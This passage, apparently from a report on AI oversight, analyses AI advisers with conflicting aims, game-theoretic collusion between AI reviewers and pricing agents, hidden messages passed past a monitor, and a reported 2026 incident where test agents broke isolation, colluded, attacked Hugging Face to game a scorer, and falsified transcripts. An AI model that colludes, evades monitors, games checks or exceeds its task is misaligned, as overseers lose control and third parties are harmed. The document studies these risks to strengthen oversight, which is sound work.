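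Developers could also try to give every adviser the overseer's values. If the errors are in random directions, the average of many advisers' values will be close to hers. With 10 possible actions and 100 possible states, the proof guarantees a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1 if there are about 530 such advisers, though fewer might be enough in practice. But the errors have to be independent, and copies of the same model have correlated errors, as do models that learned from the ratings of similar people.

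Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of AI advisers come closer to a person's aims than single advisers do. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios, and its scores stood in for a human's. The 100 advisers were the same model, each given a different rewording of its instructions. The best mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating from real people, the reduction was about 71%, or 75% if the mixture's weights didn't have to add up to 1. Mixtures of nine language models' opinions also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

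The moral scenarios are the weakest of these tests because the same model played both the human and the advisers, so any mistake it makes regardless of its instructions was part of the target. The film and survey results are more convincing, but even there the researchers measured how well the mixture matched on average, while the theorem requires it to match for every action and state.

They also computed equilibria for small invented problems and one based on film ratings, with up to six advisers. The person always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second adviser brought a significant gain. But the advisers were tables of numbers, not language models deciding what to reveal, so the experiments support the theory without showing that real AI systems would behave as it assumes.

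*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, a follow-up by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), covers the case of many users with different preferences. If providers can tailor their models to each user, a similar condition guarantees that every user does about as well as they would with an aligned model. If each provider must treat all users the same, there can be equilibria in which users learn nothing useful from the models, unless a stronger condition holds.

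### What the overseer still has to know

Most of these results require the overseer to know what an adviser wants, though none requires her to understand how it reaches its conclusions. She can be badly wrong about what it wants without noticing. Suppose she thinks the adviser in the cheap-talk example has a bias of 0.1, but its bias is 0.4. It will always say that the best setting is above 0.3, and she will always choose 0.65. Her average squared error will be about 0.106, higher than the 0.083 she would get by ignoring the adviser.

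Battaglini's method can fail in a way that is even harder to detect. Suppose adviser A secretly shares B's aims, so both want a stricter filter and less testing. The overseer still asks A for the difference and B for the sum. A reports 0.3, B reports 0.9, and she sets the strictness to 0.6 and the testing to 0.3. Both advisers get exactly what they want, and their reports don't contradict each other.

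Reading a model's reasoning or activations could help an overseer judge its advice. If these methods could reliably show which way the adviser is biased, the overseer wouldn't have to follow every step behind a recommendation. Finding the bias is a much smaller task than explaining the adviser's whole decision procedure, though the evidence so far comes mostly from tests on aims that researchers planted themselves.

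She also needs some assurance that she and the advisers will play the equilibrium. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria of such games are hard to compute and that their main theorem assumes she draws correct conclusions from everything she hears. They prove a second theorem for a person who reports her honest beliefs and tends to choose the actions that look best. This theorem assumes less about her but requires a much longer conversation. The proof needs about 120 trillion rounds to guarantee, with a 5% chance of failure, that her estimates for two actions are within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations might converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

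Their third theorem covers a more practical setup, in which the overseer tests each adviser, picks the one that gives her the best results on average, and then listens only to that one. If the convex-hull condition holds, then in every equilibrium she again gets within 2ε of what an aligned adviser would give her. Advisers she doesn't choose still care what she does, so they have a reason to offer her something better. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming instead that the advisers are at least slightly unsure of each other's preferences.

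To pick an adviser this way, she has to measure how well her decisions turn out with each one. She might slowly manage that for filters, but not for research agendas. If she instead picks the adviser she finds most persuasive, competition may make things worse. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimising language models for market success, such as sales or votes, made them misaligned.

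The commitment assumption may also become less realistic. A released model with fixed parameters comes close to satisfying it, but an agent that remembers earlier conversations and changes its approach does not. Collina and colleagues expect cheap talk to become the more relevant model for such agents, and their guarantees don't automatically apply to it.

When an overseer doesn't understand her advisers, verifiable disclosure is the most reliable way to learn from them. If she can check each fact they show her, and at least one adviser gains from exposing any given mistake, she doesn't need to know their exact aims or work out their strategies. She still needs to know that their aims really conflict and that they aren't coordinating what they tell her.

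Even then, she can learn only what at least one adviser knows or can find out. Two advisers with opposite aims may show her every test anyone has run on the filter, but if nobody knows whether its benefits will carry over to a much larger model, she won't learn it from their disagreement.

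## When AI systems with conflicting aims act on one another

An overseer can learn a good deal from AI advisers with opposed aims if they aren't coordinating what they tell her. She may miss coordination if she studies each adviser separately, because it happens between them.

In 2011 two sellers on Amazon used simple programs to set the price of a biology textbook. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out both programs' rules by watching the prices. One program charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by about 1.268, which would take a $100 book to about $23 million in 52 rounds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions that both prices reached $24 million.

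Someone who knew only the first rule would have correctly predicted a price just below the competitor's every time. They would have needed to combine both rules to foresee the $24 million price. That takes only simple arithmetic in this case, but it is much harder when each system has many options and adapts to what the others do.

### Three ways a group can fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

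- **Miscoordination** happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of pursuing it. The researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which they took to require the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.
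- **Conflict** happens when agents with different goals end up with an outcome that some could have improved on without hurting the others. In a benchmark called GovSim, groups of language models shared a resource such as a lake full of fish. Even the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.
- **Collusion** is cooperation that people don't want. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins at the stations that adopted them rose by 28% in markets with two stations.

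The driving models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion could get worse as models become more capable, because they come from the agents' goals. Even agents that serve their owners perfectly can conflict if the owners' interests differ.

Testing agents one at a time can miss all three problems. Each driving model would have done well among drivers who followed its own rules. Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had copies of the same model play a cooperation game over several generations, with later copies inheriting successful strategies. Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini had similar abilities at the start, but Claude's copies cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, while GPT-4's started at around 70% and declined,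 and Gemini's often fell below 60%.

### Predicting the outcome from the aims

An overseer who knows every system's aims could try to predict their behaviour by finding an equilibrium, in which no system gains by changing its strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, if players can choose at random. His proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one, and one slow way is to guess which options each player ever uses, then solve equations for how often they use them. Two systems with 20 options each allow about a trillion guesses (2²⁰ × 2²⁰), and two with 50 options each allow about 10³⁰.

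In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that there is probably no method that always finds a Nash equilibrium quickly. They proved that finding one is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, even with only three players. Every problem in this class has a solution, which a computer can find by following a path from a known starting point to its end. But the path can be exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players.

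This is a worst-case result, so many particular games may still be easy to solve. Games between two players with exactly opposed interests are always easy to solve, and debate has this advantage because one system's win is the other's loss. A third system or a partly shared interest removes that guarantee. If no fast method finds the equilibrium of a game, the AI systems playing the game may not find it either, so the overseer has less reason to expect them to play that equilibrium.

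Many games also have more than one equilibrium. When two cars make way for an ambulance, both pulling over to the right is an equilibrium, and so is both pulling over to the left. Knowing that both cars have the goal of letting the ambulance through isn't enough to predict which side they will choose.

### Systems that keep adapting to each other

Systems that learn from each other may never settle into an equilibrium. Suppose an automated researcher cuts corners in either its code or its data, and an AI checker has time to inspect only one of them. In each round, both make the choice that would have worked best against the other's last move. If both start with the code, they go through this cycle:

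| Round | Researcher cuts corners in | Checker inspects | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code | Code | Yes |
| 2 | Data | Code | No |
| 3 | Data | Data | Yes |
| 4 | Code | Data | No |
| 5 | Code | Code | Yes |

In equilibrium, both would choose among their options at random with equal probability. These two never do, and the cycle continues as long as they follow their rules.

An overseer can predict a cycle once she has noticed it, but some learning processes are chaotic. *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studies two players of rock-paper-scissors who gradually shift towards moves that have scored better. When ties are scored in certain ways, tiny differences in the players' starting strategies grow until their later play is completely different, even though the learning rule has no randomness. If such a difference doubled every ten rounds,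 an overseer who knew the starting strategies to one part in a million would lose track of the game after about 200 rounds. Knowing them a thousand times more precisely would let her follow it for only about 100 more rounds.

To find out how common this is, Tobias Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games*, randomly generated two-player games with many possible moves and let the players learn from experience. The players settled on a single outcome, settled on one of a huge number of possible outcomes, or behaved chaotically, depending on how they learned and how far their interests conflicted. The chaos was sometimes so complex that their behaviour was effectively random.

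These results concern simple learning rules in abstract games. Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaos of this kind in leading AI systems in early 2025, though they cite evidence that it becomes more common as the number of learners grows. A language model with fixed parameters doesn't learn this way during use, but an agent that keeps notes on its opponents might do something similar. Even in a chaotic game, an overseer may be able to predict averages, such as how often the checker catches the researcher, but she would find it much harder to predict what either will do next month.

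Speed makes instability more dangerous. In May 2010 the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. An exchange can halt trading for a few minutes while people work out what is happening. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses for AI agents in other critical settings.

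### When two reviewers gain by staying silent

Suppose the company in the filter case has two AI reviewers look for flaws before the overseer decides on each new filter. Training has left both preferring that projects go ahead. If both stay silent about a flaw, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one reports it, the silent reviewer gets 0 and the other gets 5, because the company rewards a reviewer for reporting a flaw the other didn't. If both report it, each gets 1.

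In a single round, each reviewer does better by reporting, scoring 5 instead of 3 if the other stays silent and 1 instead of 0 if the other reports. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here the overseer benefits because she hears about the flaw.

Meeting repeatedly can change this. Suppose each reviewer stays silent until the other reports a flaw, and from then on always reports. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. Permanent silence is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A reviewer that reports now gets 5, then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Silence is at least as good when

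3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the condition is δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the next round matters at least half as much as this one, neither reviewer gains by breaking the silence, even if they never exchange messages about it.

The calculation also suggests ways to make collusion harder:

- The company could pay more for a lone report. A payoff of 21 instead of 5 would raise the threshold to 18/20, or 0.9. But high rewards also encourage false alarms, so the company should pay only for flaws that someone has confirmed.
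- It could keep reports confidential. If the other reviewer found out only after five rounds, the condition would become δ⁵ ≥ 0.5, which requires a δ of about 0.87.
- It could replace the reviewers often. If each had only a 40% chance of being there for the next round, δ could be at most 0.4. This would fail if the reviewers cared about what happened after they left, for instance because they wanted projects to go ahead whoever reviewed them.

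Reaching the threshold makes lasting silence possible but not inevitable. Reporting every flaw is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, so the overseer can't tell from the payoffs alone whether the reviewers will settle on silence or reporting.

### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Researchers have tested whether learning systems find such arrangements by themselves, mostly in experiments on price-setting. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning algorithms set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each algorithm was designed to increase its own firm's profit. The algorithms had no instructions to collude and could communicate only through their prices.

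The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices. With two firms, they typically gained between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. To find out why, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This is a milder version of the reviewers' strategy, because the punishment is temporary.

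These algorithms usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, longer than any real shop could wait. Language models may need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on models such as GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents were charging well above the competitive level. Small changes to innocent-looking instructions, such as how strongly they stressed long-term profit, affected how high prices went. The agents' written plans suggested that they avoided price cuts partly because they were concerned about starting a price war.

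Algorithms can set high prices without having learned to punish each other. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) argue that some apparent collusion happens because the algorithms stop exploring too early to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. An overseer would want to know which explanation is right, because making the algorithms explore more would help if they had stopped too early but might not if they had learned to punish each other.

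German petrol stations provide some evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2020) found that in markets with two stations, margins rose only where both had adopted a pricing algorithm. This would be expected if the algorithms had learned to compete less aggressively with each other, but the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used algorithms.

In all these cases, the harm comes from a relationship between the systems. A pricing agent that gives avoiding a price war as its reason may be accurately describing a sensible business decision, but customers pay too much because its competitor has reached the same conclusion.

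### Whether a system gains by being readable

People need to be able to read AI systems in order to oversee them, and sometimes the systems themselves gain by being readable. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose both reviewers submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, stay silent. Otherwise, report.*

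Both reviewers stay silent and get 3 each. If either submits any other program, the other will report, and the one that switched will get at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so they can sustain cooperation in a single round, without the threat of later punishment.

This program is fragile because one extra space in the other program's text ends the cooperation. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and copies the result. Two such programs always cooperate, after about 20 nested simulations on average. Against this program, one that always reports would get 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, which is much less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

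The ability to read each other's programs could help AI agents from rival companies keep agreements that people want kept, such as a promise to delete private data. But the reviewers used the same ability to hide a flaw from the overseer, so making AI systems readable to each other can also help them collude.

An AI system with an opponent may benefit from being hard to read. Suppose an agent is selling computing time and its reasoning shows that it would accept $40. A buyer who can read this will offer $40, even if the buyer would have paid $70. Hammond and colleagues point out that self-interested agents have a reason to keep information private. If developers train agents against opponents that can read the agents' reasoning, they may reward reasoning that reveals less, which people will also find harder to read.

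Giving overseers private access would remove part of this problem. The company could let its own staff read the agent's reasoning while keeping it from the buyer, so the agent would lose nothing by writing down its lowest price. This would work only as long as the reasoning didn't leak, and it wouldn't help an outside overseer whom the company didn't trust. Hammond and colleagues also describe proposals that let agents reveal a fact only if doing so won't make them worse off.

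Commitments create another reason to exclude people. A threat or promise is more credible if nobody can cancel it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were dead. Hammond and colleagues warn that a commitment made through an AI agent may likewise be credible only to the extent that a person can't intervene. An actor that wants to be believed therefore has a reason to give up oversight that could correct mistakes.

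### Whether diversity can prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can readily prevent collusion, even among extremely capable AI systems. He developed the argument in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022). Collusion is easiest for a few similar systems that meet repeatedly and can communicate freely. Developers can avoid those conditions by using many systems with different designs, training, knowledge and goals, and by limiting what the systems remember and whom they can talk to. Developers can also reward systems for exposing each other's mistakes.

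Drexler's best point is that an overseer may need only one system to speak up, so colluders need nearly every system to cooperate. Suppose ten systems check a filter and each has an 80% chance of going along with a cover-up. All ten will go along about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) if they decide independently, but 80% of the time if they are copies that always make the same decision.

The result of that calculation also depends heavily on how different the systems really are. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and much of the training text is the same. Hammond and colleagues note that models derived from the same base may reason about each other more easily. Some philosophers argue that a player facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Two reviewers that reasoned this way could stay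 silent without reading each other's programs or expecting to meet again.

Another objection is that limits on communication may make agents less productive, since agents that share results can get more done, so companies will want to let them talk. The limits may also not work. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model past an equally capable monitor. It succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5, and neither had been trained to do this.

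One honest system also helps only if the overseer can tell that it is right. If nine AI reviewers call a filter safe and the tenth points to a page the filter wrongly discarded, she can check the page. If the tenth can offer only a long argument she can't follow, she has to weigh its opinion against the other nine.

Drexler's argument is a good reason to build oversight out of different models, but it takes experiments to establish whether today's models differ enough. *Colosseum* (2026) belongs to a new line of research on auditing groups of AI agents for collusion, though the largest relevant case so far was an accident rather than an experiment.

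### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but some found a way to exchange messages, and several days later many were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

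The incident provides little evidence about AI systems with conflicting aims, because the agents weren't rivals. About 95% were copies of one internal OpenAI model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases. The incident was still collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because the agents cooperated where OpenAI had intended them not to.

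The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents tried to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. Within hours, they had worked out answers that would have earned full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a second check would disqualify those answers. According to METR, OpenAI wasn't using such a check. The agents spent days planning how to defeat the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

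Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, but the attack went on without it. An overseer who had read one agent's reasoning might have learned why that agent joined, but she couldn't have learned from it how large the group was, or that hundreds of others were acting on the same mistaken belief.

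The group also did things that a lone agent had no reason to do. Agents that were near the end of their runs, or thought they had already failed, carried out experiments that could ruin their own results but would give the others useful information. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed to do this, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In the reviewers' game, each system stayed silent only because it benefited from silence, but many of these agents helped with no prospect of a return. A company that relied only on changing their incentives might therefore not have stopped them.

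Nobody had designed the group's organisation. One agent became a coordinator and gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Others developed rules for who could change shared files, including holds and vetoes. In one case an agent waited for an absent colleague, announced that it would take over, did so when nobody objected, and later received thanks. Another allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead. Agents also overwrote each other's work, so the group suffered from miscoordination even while colluding.

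METR thinks the group of agents reached some results that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even in a long run. But it cautions that the agents never found a general way to cheat the scorer during this period, and that some of their coordination may have been a distraction.

OpenAI had used almost none of the protections Drexler recommends, so the incident doesn't refute him. Nearly all the agents were copies of the same model, with similar tasks and the same goal of passing. The one protection OpenAI had intended was isolation, and it failed. The incident is good evidence that similar agents can quickly start colluding once they can communicate, but we can infer little from it about how a varied group would have behaved.

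### Using AI to find out what the group did

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each had been only two million tokens long, one person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would have needed about 70 years to read them all.

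The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check thoroughly. One missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents doing the analysis also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one described a deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive.

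GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but doubts it would have caught any. It also suggests that reading about collusion might have made the analysts more likely to collude. Using a different company's model to check a sample of the work would have reduced this risk, for the reason Drexler gives.

Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it can't rule out more successful falsifications. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, and the investigators revised their account considerably after it gave them a fuller set. For example, they had mistaken part of one agent's name for the name of a phase in a joint project.

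METR believes that people with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but says that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI. Infocom, a Greek trade publication, reports that the September paper by Pachocki, Clark, Hinton, Bengio and others on an intelligence explosion cites the incident as an example of how difficult oversight has become. Dawn Song of Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author of the paper, argues that people already need AI systems to monitor agents.
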